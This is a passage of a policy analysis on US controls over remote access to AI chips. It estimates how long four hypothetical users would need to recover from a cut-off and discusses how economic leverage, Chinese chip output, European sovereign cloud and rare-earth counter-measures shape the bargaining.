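Malaysia has chosen to comply with US AI chip rules. On 18 November its government said data centres must follow them, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Six days later Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related entities. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had data centre operators instructed not to host or serve the seven.

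Malaysia could lose investment whether it complies with Washington or defies it. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and García Herrero estimates that more than 45% of the country's live capacity has links to China. But the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in that period, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with around 38 billion from China. Defying Washington would also put new chips at risk for every operator, including those with no Chinese customers.

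A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity customers had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said that operators reserved electricity far ahead of demand, so some of this capacity was speculative before the rule. American cloud companies could also take over space that Chinese tenants leave.

### Compute in other countries

Very little AI compute outside China has both a provider and chips beyond US reach. Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 data centre projects, covering 123 countries and about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. US companies operate 56% of the AI projects by value, domestic companies operate 19%, and Chinese companies operate almost none. The remaining 25% have no identified operator.

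Chinese companies operated 5% of all projects by value. This figure is probably too low, because China publishes little about its own data centres. Abroad, Chinese operators were concentrated in a few African and South Asian countries, such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. They were the only identified operators in 8 countries, compared with 26 for US companies.

India, South Korea and Taiwan each have more than $10 billion of data centre projects with no identified US or Chinese operator. These would suit a customer trying to avoid American companies, but most such data centres still use Nvidia chips, which the November rule also covers there.

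European plans have the same weakness. The European Union intends to build seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to a Xinhua report in November. They should come online in mid-2028 (Stan 2026, *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents*). That is too late for a European company that lost access to American cloud providers next year, and the centres will probably depend on US-designed chips when they open.

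The Gulf states are building on a larger scale, also with American technology. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and US partners announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate its first gigawatt with Nvidia chips, so that part will be non-US only by location. The same month, Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, agreed to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. Its data centres will be non-US by location and provider, but Washington must still approve the chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that adversaries may increasingly target such sites to harm a rival, as the drone strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf showed.

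Huawei could eventually offer these countries a complete alternative. It is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But every chip it exports is unavailable to Chinese customers. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, countries outside China would together receive about 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than three times what Tencent rents under its single contract in Japan.

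## Estimated recovery times for four kinds of user

China would need 7 to 49 months to replace its rented compute, but that is a national figure. A single customer's wait also depends on its software, its contracts and its place in the queue for chips. The four users below are invented, but many of the inputs to their estimates come from real prices, migrations and chip counts. An input is "measured" if someone recorded it in a real case, "inferred" if it follows from published figures, and "assumed" if it is a judgement.

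Each user works on its contract, data, porting and capacity at the same time, so its recovery time is the length of the slowest step minus any notice it had. The loss formula then gives the cost over 24 months. The low column uses the inputs that hurt the user least, and the high column uses those that hurt it most. Each staff member is assumed to cost $15,000 a month.

### A software firm that uses a model through an interface

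This firm sells a customer support tool that sends every question to an American AI model, and it has no second supplier. The model supports work worth an assumed $1 million a month. In the hypothetical cut-off, the US government orders American model companies to stop serving the firm without notice.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, months | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inferred from pay-as-you-go pricing |
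| Data, months | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Porting, months | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | Assumed |
| Capacity, months | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Assumed |
| Lasting gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Assumed |
| Cost of the move | $5,000 | $23,000 | $135,000 | Assumed, three engineers |

Porting is usually quick for a firm like this, but it could take three months if the firm has trained a model on its own data or its customers must approve the change. The new provider can also run out of capacity. In July, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because demand had outgrown its compute, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). If many firms left American models in the same week, they could be turned away too.

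In the central case, the firm recovers in two weeks and loses $2.9 million. About $2.4 million of that comes from the substitute model doing the job slightly worse for the rest of the two years.

### A developer renting 5,000 chips in Malaysia

A Chinese start-up rents 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre. Such arrangements are common. Aolani Cloud, an Nvidia partner, has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder. The 5,000 chips have a combined TPP of 79 million, more than six times the threshold in the November rule. They are about as powerful as the 2,300 newer chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia. Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train one.

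The developer has all its compute in Malaysia and gets the 90 days' notice in the rule (measured). At October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, its rent is $10 million a month. The calculation uses this rent as the value of the work, although the true value is probably higher.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, months | 0 | 1 | 6 | Assumed |
| Data, months | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | Inferred from line speeds |
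| Porting, months | 1 | 4 | 12 | Low measured, central assumed, high inferred |
| Capacity, months | 3 | 10 | 20 | Inferred from Chinese chip output |
| Lasting gap | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Inferred from training speeds on Ascend chips |
| Cost of the move | $1 million | $4 million | $9 million | Staffing assumed (40 engineers), other prices measured |

The low value for porting is the month that the Shenzhen team needed to get DeepSeek-V4-Pro training stably on Ascend chips. The high value, 12 months, is roughly the time DeepSeek is allowing itself between serving models on Ascend and training one there. Even that may be too short for some developers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for an earlier model, R2, on Ascend, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

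The capacity figures are calculated as if everyone who loses rented compute waits in one queue. If Chinese factories could use only Chinese memory, they would need about 20 months to replace the median estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents. A customer in the middle of the queue would wait ten months, and the last customer would wait 20. The low value is the average wait if the country had lost only 600,000 H100-equivalents and every Chinese chip went to the customers who lost access.

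The lasting gap remains after the developer gets chips with the same total peak speed as before, because those chips do less useful work. The earlier comparison of training speeds implied a gap of about 0.7 with untuned software and 0.15 after tuning, and the central value is close to the midpoint. The developer should be able to afford the same peak speed. It would need about 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which would cost $200 million if each costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. A start-up that could not raise that sum would have to rent the chips from a Chinese cloud provider.

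Obtaining capacity is the slowest step. The developer recovers seven months after the cut-off, in mid-September 2027, and loses $142 million, or 59% of the value of its work over the two years. The wait accounts for $70 million of the loss and the lasting gap for $68 million.

If no other restricted customer used the same data centre, the developer could keep about 760 H100s without a licence and lose $21 million less. If it had paid a year's rent in advance and the provider refused to refund it, the loss would rise by $120 million. The contract therefore affects the developer's losses more than its recovery time.

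### A platform with chips at home and abroad

A large Chinese internet company has compute equal to 100,000 H100s, worth $200 million a month at the same price. It rents 35% of this abroad, close to the 36% that ChinaTalk's count implies for the whole country. Those 35,000 H100-equivalents are about as much compute as Tencent's contract in Japan covers.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
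| Share of compute lost | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | Central inferred, others assumed |
| Contract, months | 0 | 0 | 3 | Assumed |
| Data, months | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | Inferred from line speeds |
| Porting, months | 0 | 2 | 6 | Assumed |
| Capacity, months | 1 | 5 | 10 | Inferred from chip output, with an assumed place in the queue |
| Lasting gap | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Central assumed, others inferred |
| Cost of the move | $0.5 million | $7 million | $19 million | Staffing assumed (200 engineers), other prices measured |

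The company loses only a fifth of its compute in the low case because the rule lets it keep rented chips for recommending products and videos. Its engineers already use Huawei chips, so porting takes less time and the software gap is smaller. It regularly buys from Chinese chipmakers, so it will probably be in the front half of the queue, where the average wait is five months. It can easily afford the replacement. About 70,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost $1.4 billion, less than a fifth of the $7.6 billion Alibaba spent on capital investment between July and September, according to the Associated Press.

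The gap would be wider if the company kept its budget fixed. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on a 950DT buys about 0.10 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about 70% less than the 0.34 trillion it buys on Nvidia's B300. The two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar, so a company that mainly serves trained models would lose much less. Tencent's spending is expected to fall, so a fixed budget is a realistic possibility.

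In the central case, the platform recovers two months after the cut-off and loses $609 million. That is more than four times the developer's loss, but only 13% of the value of the platform's work. This estimate assumes that the platform used all of its notice. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still undecided in early December, according to AsiaOne. A platform that waited until February to order chips would need five months instead of two to recover and would lose another $147 million.

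### A bank built on one American cloud

The last user is a bank in a country allied with the United States, though a ministry would face much the same work. The bank's databases, identity checks and payment software all depend on one American provider's proprietary services, which support work worth an assumed $20 million a month. In this scenario, which is also hypothetical, a political dispute leads the US government to order the provider to stop serving the bank immediately.

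A bank would restore payments and account access first, so its calculation has two stages. It has none of the value until these essential services return, and then lacks an assumed 40% until it has rebuilt the rest.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, months | 0 | 1 | 3 | Assumed |
| Data (1 petabyte), months | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | Low inferred, others assumed |
| Porting essential services, months | 1 | 4 | 6 | Measured at other organisations |
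| Porting everything, months | 12 | 24 | 36 | Low and central inferred, high assumed |
| Capacity, months | 1 | 2 | 6 | Assumed, for ordinary servers |
| Lasting gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Assumed |
| Cost of the move | $18 million | $72 million | $180 million | Staffing assumed, high inferred from one customer's estimate |

The times for essential services are based on Parler's five weeks, the media company's four months and the six months 37signals took to move its applications. The low value for the whole move and the high value for its cost both come from one cloud customer's estimate to the CMA of 12 months' work for about 1,000 employees. The central value for the whole move is the shortest time any whole organisation took in the planned migrations described earlier.

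The bank recovers fully after 24 months and loses $312 million. Porting is by far the slowest step. The dollar figure understates the harm of the first four months, since a bank that could not process payments for that long would probably collapse or need a government rescue.

### Recovery times and losses compared

Each cell gives the low, central and high results. The last column is the central loss divided by the value of all the user's work over 24 months.

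| User | Slowest step | Recovery time, months | Lasting gap | Loss over 24 months | Central loss as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm using a model through an interface | Porting | 0.1 / 0.5 / 3 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.3 | $0.1m / $2.9m / $9.4m | 12% |
| Developer with 5,000 chips in Malaysia | Capacity | 0 / 7 / 17 | 0.15 / 0.4 / 0.7 | $37m / $142m / $228m | 59% |
| Chinese platform | Capacity | 0 / 2 / 7 | 0.15 / 0.3 / 0.7 | $144m / $609m / $1,909m | 13% |
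| Bank on one American cloud | Porting | 12 / 24 / 36 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.2 | $126m / $312m / $444m | 65% |

The low and high results are extreme because they occur only if all the inputs are favourable or all are unfavourable. The dollar figures also depend on the assumed value of the work, so the times and shares are safer to compare across users.

### What happens when the inputs change

The next table changes one thing at a time and shows the central loss in millions of dollars.

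| Change | Software firm | Developer | Platform | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 142 | 609 | 312 |
| No egress fees | 2.9 | 141 | 608 | 312 |
| Porting time halved by coding agents | 2.6 | 140 | 606 | 180 |
| A year's notice | 2.4 | 100 | 511 | 192 |
| Chinese chip output doubled | 2.9 | 112 | 511 | 312 |

Free egress makes almost no difference to any of the four users. Faster porting with coding agents cuts the bank's loss by 42% but hardly helps the two Chinese users, who would still be waiting for chips when their software was ready. Coding agents therefore weaken a control on ordinary cloud services much more than a control on scarce AI chips. The bank's result assumes that agents would also halve the time spent on checking, but the trials on chip migrations suggest they would not.

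With a year's notice, the average developer could replace its chips before the cut-off, but it would still lose $100 million, almost all of it because the replacements would do less useful work. Doubling China's chip output would shorten the wait for replacements. It could also let a developer that could pay for about 1.7 times as many chips fully make up for their lower speed.

Huawei's output is unlikely to double soon enough to matter here. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that all of it could yield tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. But memory is the tighter limit, and with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output in 2028 would barely exceed this year's.

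Smuggling could help sooner. If smugglers brought in 312,000 H100-equivalents every year, as ChinaTalk estimates they did in 2025, and the chips went to customers who had lost rented compute, the average wait would fall from ten months to under seven, and the developer's loss would fall to about $121 million. But smuggled chips may be hard to use in large clusters because Nvidia does not service them.

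For the developer, the estimated loss depends mostly on its place in the queue and the lasting gap. Moving the place in the queue from its low to its high value changes the loss by $96 million, and doing the same with the gap changes it by $94 million. Porting changes it by about $19 million, and the time needed for the contract and the data does not affect it. Over five years, the effect of the queue stays at $96 million, but that of the gap grows to about $290 million. The gap is also one of the least certain inputs, since it rests on one team's measurements of one model.

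### How published forecasts compare

Published forecasts mostly concern release dates, lost business and chip output, but some can be compared with these estimates. One is a warning that losing foreign compute could lengthen Moonshot's release cycle from six months to 12 or more. In the central case, the Malaysian developer does as much computing in 24 months as it used to do in about ten. If each release needed six months of its old compute, it would complete 1.7 releases over the 24 months instead of four, or one every 14 months.

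The two estimates agree fairly well, although company insiders supplied the Moonshot forecast and may have reasons to exaggerate. The forecast's timing is a little odd, because Kimi K3 was available by July and a six-month cycle would put K4 in January, before the February deadline. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing Reuters and The Information, reports that insiders instead expect K4 in mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its foreign compute. Moonshot may therefore expect to lose access early, or to lose capacity it had planned to add. Z.AI wanted to release GLM-5.5 in November and now aims for the end of the year, but the release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Cornelißen also blames American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), so some of the delay would remain even if Chinese developers kept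 all their chips.

Estimates of how much compute China rents suggest that the queue could be shorter. King puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the lower end is more likely, because the upper figure includes nearly all the compute available to rent worldwide. If the total is 670,000, the developer would recover in a little over three months and lose about $120 million.

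The news summary *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the price Tencent agreed in Japan, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 360,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the compute that China rents. Some of this business may only be delayed, and some may come from customers outside China. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and run finished models overseas. That would make it easier to stay below the rule's threshold, because an operator can run separate copies of a model at several small sites.

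Researchers disagree about how much training the rule disrupts. Rented foreign compute seems suitable for large training runs, because the chips exchange results inside the data centre and a slow connection to China matters little. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance used chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models, and Cornelißen cites a report that foreign Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3. ChinaTalk, however, argues that delays between China and foreign data centres probably make rented compute unsuitable for large training runs. If that were right, most rented chips would be serving finished models, which move to Chinese hardware more easily, and the losses estimated above would be too high.

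Chip forecasts imply a much longer effect than the recovery times do. Huawei's first chip with a peak speed close to the B200's, the Ascend 970, should arrive in late 2028, nearly two years after the February deadline. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The average developer would be working again by the autumn of 2027 but, on that forecast, would be at a disadvantage to competitors with the newest Nvidia chips for several more years.

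## How leverage changes once users can leave

By September 2027, when the average developer that rented chips in Malaysia has its work running again, it loses less by refusing a US demand than it would have in February. Leverage is what a user loses by refusing a demand. If Washington offers to restore access in return for a concession, the user weighs the concession against what it would lose by staying cut off. Part of that loss ends when the user recovers, but the lasting gap remains.

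The table applies this to the four invented users from the earlier estimates. Each figure is the central estimate, in millions of dollars, of the loss over the next 24 months for a user that refuses on that date.

| User | On the day of the cut-off | Once the user has recovered | Fall in leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm using a model through an interface | 2.9 | 2.4 | 16% |
| Developer with 5,000 chips in Malaysia | 142 | 96 | 32% |
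| Chinese platform | 609 | 504 | 17% |
| Bank on one American cloud | 312 | 48 | 85% |

Washington's leverage over the bank almost disappears after two years, because the bank's main obstacle to leaving was rebuilding its systems. Its leverage over the developer falls by only a third, because Chinese chips still do less useful work. A demand that would cost the developer $120 million to meet would probably succeed in February and fail in September.

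The lasting gap could shrink or grow. If better software cut the developer's gap from 0.4 to 0.15, the cost of refusing would drop to $36 million. But if Nvidia's chips keep improving faster than Huawei's, as Epoch AI expects, renewed access would be worth more than the compute the developer lost, and leverage could rise without any new controls.

### Trade dependence and chokepoints

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Nazi Germany had bought so much from the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe that they could not easily do without its business. Hirschman traced a country's influence over a trading partner to its ability to stop the trade. That influence depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, how long and painful its adjustment would be, and how strongly groups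 inside the partner country wanted the trade to continue. For compute, the length of the adjustment is the recovery time, and the interested groups include Chinese AI companies that would rather buy from Nvidia than from Huawei.

Hirschman (2009), in *Beyond asymmetry*, first published in 1978, criticised this early work for neglecting how dependence can undo itself. A country that depends on a larger one has good reason to watch the relationship closely, while the larger one has many other concerns. The dependent country therefore tends to work harder to escape than the dominant one does to prevent it.

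Later scholars studied networks rather than pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, such as SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"), provided it has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States could watch internet traffic through its technology companies, for example, but lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. In AI compute, Nvidia's chips are the hub and BIS is the agency. Shutting Chinese developers out weakens the panopticon effect, because US intelligence agencies can learn less about developers that have moved to Chinese data centres.

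In Farrell and Newman's view, how long such power lasts depends on how a state uses it. Users stay in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Oil is hard to use as a chokepoint because the market has many sellers and no central hub.

### Why the last suppliers matter most

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a model with three stages. Governments first decide whether to subsidise domestic suppliers or restrict foreign ones. A dominant country, the hegemon, then tells foreign firms to meet its demands or lose every input it controls. Production follows. A firm accepts if

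value with access − cost of the demand ≥ value without access

The most the hegemon can extract from a country is the gap between what the country gets with access to the hegemon's network and what it gets without access. The hegemon can widen this gap by making its own network more attractive or the alternatives worse. A foreign government that expects this supports a domestic alternative, even a less efficient one, to raise what its country gets without access.

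In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, every other country's best response is to cut itself off completely. All of them end up worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it. The result depends on domestic substitutes that improve as more local firms use them. Payment systems fit this better than chips do, since a country can't expand chip production just by adding users.

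Power in the model also rises steeply as the hegemon approaches full control of an input. A standard formula for substitution between suppliers illustrates why. If a supplier accounts for a share s of a customer's spending on an input, losing that supplier multiplies the cost of getting the same service by

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

where e measures how easily customers switch. The table assumes that e is 3, meaning that a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 3%.

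| Share of the supplier that leaves | Cost of the same service without it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times as much |
| 85% | 2.6 times as much |
| 93% | 3.8 times as much |
| 95% | 4.5 times as much |

A customer benefits far more from reducing its dependence on a supplier from 95% to 85% than from 50% to 40%. China has already reduced its dependence substantially. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese designers had supplied about a third of the compute available to Chinese users at the end of 2025. European users rely almost entirely on Nvidia, so by this measure the United States has more power over its allies than over China, the target of its rule.

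Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon can gain by limiting its own ability to coerce, for instance through an international organisation. Other countries then have less reason to build alternatives, and the hegemon keeps more of its power.

### How a control weakens itself

The threat of losing access can be enough to make users look for alternatives. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western politicians discussed cutting it off from SWIFT but did not do so at the time. According to Farrell and Newman, Vladimir Putin argued that sanctions were pushing countries to set up their own payment systems, and Russia reportedly took an interest in a blockchain-based system for itself and its neighbours, which would have no central operator for a foreign government to pressure.

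*International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) provides broader evidence of this behaviour. It measures how far countries depended on each other's exports over 20 years, giving more weight to goods that are hard to buy elsewhere. When relations between two countries worsened, they adjusted their trade in anticipation of future disputes. The paper describes this as building up power, which a country can do by making the other side more dependent or by becoming less dependent itself.

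A user that has paid to move cannot recover the money by going back, so lifting a control does not undo the preparation. The developer in Malaysia would probably still want Nvidia chips if Washington let it return, since they would close a gap that costs it $4 million a month. But it would have little reason to abandon software that already runs on Chinese chips. If it kept 40% of its work on them, a second cut-off would cost it about $83 million over two years, compared with $142 million for the first. Lifting the control would therefore restore most of Nvidia's sales but much less of Washington's leverage.

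Washington eased one control in January 2026, when it began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but Tan calls Beijing's response lukewarm. Beijing had been requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips and was reportedly considering its own import restrictions. Tencent's plan to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 suggests that the companies were more eager to buy. A state that has decided to become independent of foreign suppliers can therefore stop its companies from returning to them, even when returning would be profitable.

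In May 2026, six months before the remote-access rule, Tan argued that controls on cloud access could strengthen Washington's bargaining position. Permission to buy Nvidia's weaker chips was worth less to Chinese companies while they could rent its best ones abroad, so closing the rental route would make that permission more valuable, especially for chips slightly better than China's own. The drawback, in Tan's view, is that Washington can use this leverage "only once".

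Substitutes also improve when a control sends them customers. China gave the third phase of its national chip fund 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in May 2024, but its chipmakers also need developers to find the faults that appear when training real models. DeepSeek has published software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which saves later developers some of the work. A developer that moves next year will have an easier time than one that moved in 2025, and each new customer gives Huawei more reason to invest in its software.

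### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia and others who favour selling to China argue that every lost American sale helps to fund Huawei. They can point to 2018, when Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers, then reversed the decision within months. Farrell and Newman write that the cut-off appears to have led Beijing to seriously rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Huawei's revenue from AI chips has since grown quickly, to $4.73 billion a quarter according to Futurum. If Tencent moved half of its planned 2027 Nvidia spending to Huawei, Huawei would gain about $2 billion, or six weeks of AI chip revenue at that rate.

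The opposing argument is that Huawei already sells everything it can make. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, Tencent's $2 billion would buy about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, almost a third of this year's production. Tencent could get them only if other customers went without. Paying more would not ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory or improve SMIC's low yields, so extra orders would lengthen the queue and raise prices.

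Those who blame the controls can reasonably reply that high prices increase profits, and that a company is more willing to build a factory if it expects its customers to stay. Lenders will back CXMT's expected expansion in high-bandwidth memory more readily if Huawei has buyers for every chip. Software can improve before new factories are built. The Shenzhen team that tuned DeepSeek's model for Ascend got almost three times as much useful work out of the same hardware.

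Supporters of controls answer that more money would not let SMIC buy the lithography machines it is barred from importing. They also doubt that Beijing needed controls to push it toward self-sufficiency. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, four years before the ZTE case, and kept pressing companies to buy domestic chips after Washington had offered them H200s. If the government would have created demand for domestic chips anyway, American sales would have delayed self-sufficiency by less than Nvidia claims.

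The evidence favors the manufacturing argument for the next two years. New orders cannot produce much more memory before 2028, while losing rented compute hurts Chinese developers from February. Beyond 2028, which argument is stronger depends on whether China's factories mainly lack money or machines. Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese memory. Nvidia's case would be stronger if Huawei made far more than that, particularly if memory makers had expanded because of orders that companies like Tencent moved from Nvidia. Output near or below the projection would mean that machines were the main limit.

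The November rule probably speeds up the software side most, because it gives developers who had avoided Ascend chips a reason to learn them. That shortens recovery after any later cut-off, even if China makes no more chips than it otherwise would have.

### Europe prepares to leave

European governments are preparing for cut-offs that Washington has not threatened. The risk became concrete in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Europeans had also worried for years about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from American providers even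 when it is stored abroad.

Ruohonen and colleagues judge that two earlier European efforts, the pan-European cloud project Gaia-X and a planned EU certification scheme for cloud services, seem to have failed, partly because of political infighting. In 2025 the European Commission published an updated Cloud Sovereignty Framework for public buyers, which grades providers on a five-level scale across eight dimensions. The highest level requires full EU control, with only EU law applying and no critical dependence on non-EU parties.

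The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, part of a June 2026 package, would make such assessments a legal duty. Public bodies would have to consider how sensitive their data is, the consequences of unlawful access, how a loss of service would affect public order, and whether to use several providers. The public order test comes closest to addressing the concern about a cut-off, but a second provider would help with that concern only if it were also outside US reach.

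European spending on sovereign cloud services has grown from a low base. In October 2025, the European Commission opened a tender for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. The research firm Gartner forecast in February 2026 that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would cost tens of billions of euros, but much of that money will probably go to Nvidia.

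A country that buys "sovereign" AI services can still depend on foreign suppliers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies sell "sovereign" clouds, language models and AI factories (data centres built for AI) to governments, and so get to define what the word means. The paper compares these deals with the twentieth-century concessions that gave American and European oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource while AI companies offer to build one. This difference affects leverage, because a country that nationalised its oil industry still had the oil, but a country that took over an AI factory would need a foreign supplier to replace its chips as they aged.

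Europe can still reduce American leverage without replacing all American technology. By the formula above, a customer that moved 15% of its spending from a dominant supplier to an independent one would avoid most of the extra cost of a cut-off. European providers such as OVHcloud could supply that share of ordinary cloud services today, but Europe has no comparable supplier of AI chips.

Allies could also do more damage to American leverage than China can. Farrell and Newman, following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, think rapid change would most plausibly come from US allies deciding that Washington is abusing its position. Those allies control important hubs or could build alternatives. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and the two largest suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. US controls on China's chip factories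 would be much weaker without Dutch and South Korean cooperation.

South-East Asia is less able to resist US chip controls, though it has more reason to hesitate before accepting them. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which let it bring American chips and Chinese customers together. US lawmakers are pushing to add more export controls to the annual defence bill. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could lead some of the region's data centres to choose Chinese chips instead, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

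### China's counter-leverage

China can also harm the United States for insisting on a demand. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and US defence companies depend on them. The strongest magnets need rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply.

Since April 2025, Beijing has used this power to require a licence for each export sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for missiles and electric vehicles. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more and claimed authority over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this claim with the one the United States has long made over foreign chips. Tan describes the October controls as partly a response to the US extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries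 of blacklisted Chinese companies. China then suspended the October controls for a year and the United States did the same with its subsidiary rule, so counter-leverage has already persuaded Washington to pause one export control.

The truce that followed was due to end on 10 November 2026. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension in September and said the two sides were exploring a bigger deal. China confirmed its part on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The extension covers only the October 2025 controls, and the licence system from April 2025 remains in force.

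The US rule on remote access came a week later. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). But within days the commerce ministry extended its suspension of restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and other minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. Beijing seems to be keeping its strongest measures for the negotiations, though it has shown that it will retaliate on a smaller scale during a truce. In August it tightened controls on exports of drone parts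 to the United States in response to American measures, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

The deadlines fall close together:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The truce ends, including China's suspension of its October 2025 controls |
| 19 January | The public comment period on the US rule closes |
| 27 January | China's suspension on gallium, germanium and antimony ends |
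| 17 February | Existing data centres need a licence to keep serving restricted customers above the threshold |

A bargaining formula in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) sets the concession a country makes at half the difference between the pressure it faces and the pressure on its opponent. Suppose the US rule puts $10 billion of pressure on China, and a mineral cut-off would put $6 billion on the United States. China would then concede something worth $2 billion, compared with $5 billion if it could not retaliate. If Chinese users later recovered as the developer in Malaysia does, the pressure on China would fall by about a third, to $6.8 billion, and the concession would fall by 80%, to $0.4 billion. When China can retaliate, Washington can therefore lose most of its bargaining power long before Chinese users have fully recovered.

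The same model allows for a public that resents coercion. If a government's supporters tolerate a 20% shortage before they complain, a control that removes 25% of the country's compute creates only as much pressure as a 5% loss would if they tolerated no shortage. China's description of the rule as coercion may help raise that tolerance at home.

Harvard Gazette's *when global trade is about more than money* (2025) summarises Liu and Yang's finding that China has more influence over its trading partners than the size of its economy implies, while the United States has less. Their measure concerns trade, however, and Clayton and colleagues find that American power relies heavily on financial services. Washington could answer a mineral embargo with financial sanctions, which would extend the bargaining well beyond chips and magnets.

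American users of rare earths can also leave their Chinese suppliers. Because China makes 93% of magnets, a small amount of new supply elsewhere would make a large difference. On the same formula, raising the share of magnets made outside China from 7% to 17% would lower the cost of doing without Chinese supply from 3.8 to 2.4 times the original. New mines, refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so they will not help by 10 January. By the time they open, Chinese developers may also have replaced much of the compute they rented, leaving each government with less power over the other than it has this winter.

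## Consequences for AI rules enforced through cloud providers

Governments can withhold compute through export controls and trade bargaining, but they can also use their authority over compute to oversee developers who keep their access. A government could require cloud providers to identify who is training very powerful models, report the largest training runs and stop work that breaks safety rules. These requirements work only while developers stay with providers that are subject to them, and while powerful models need enough compute for a provider to notice.

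### How providers could oversee developers

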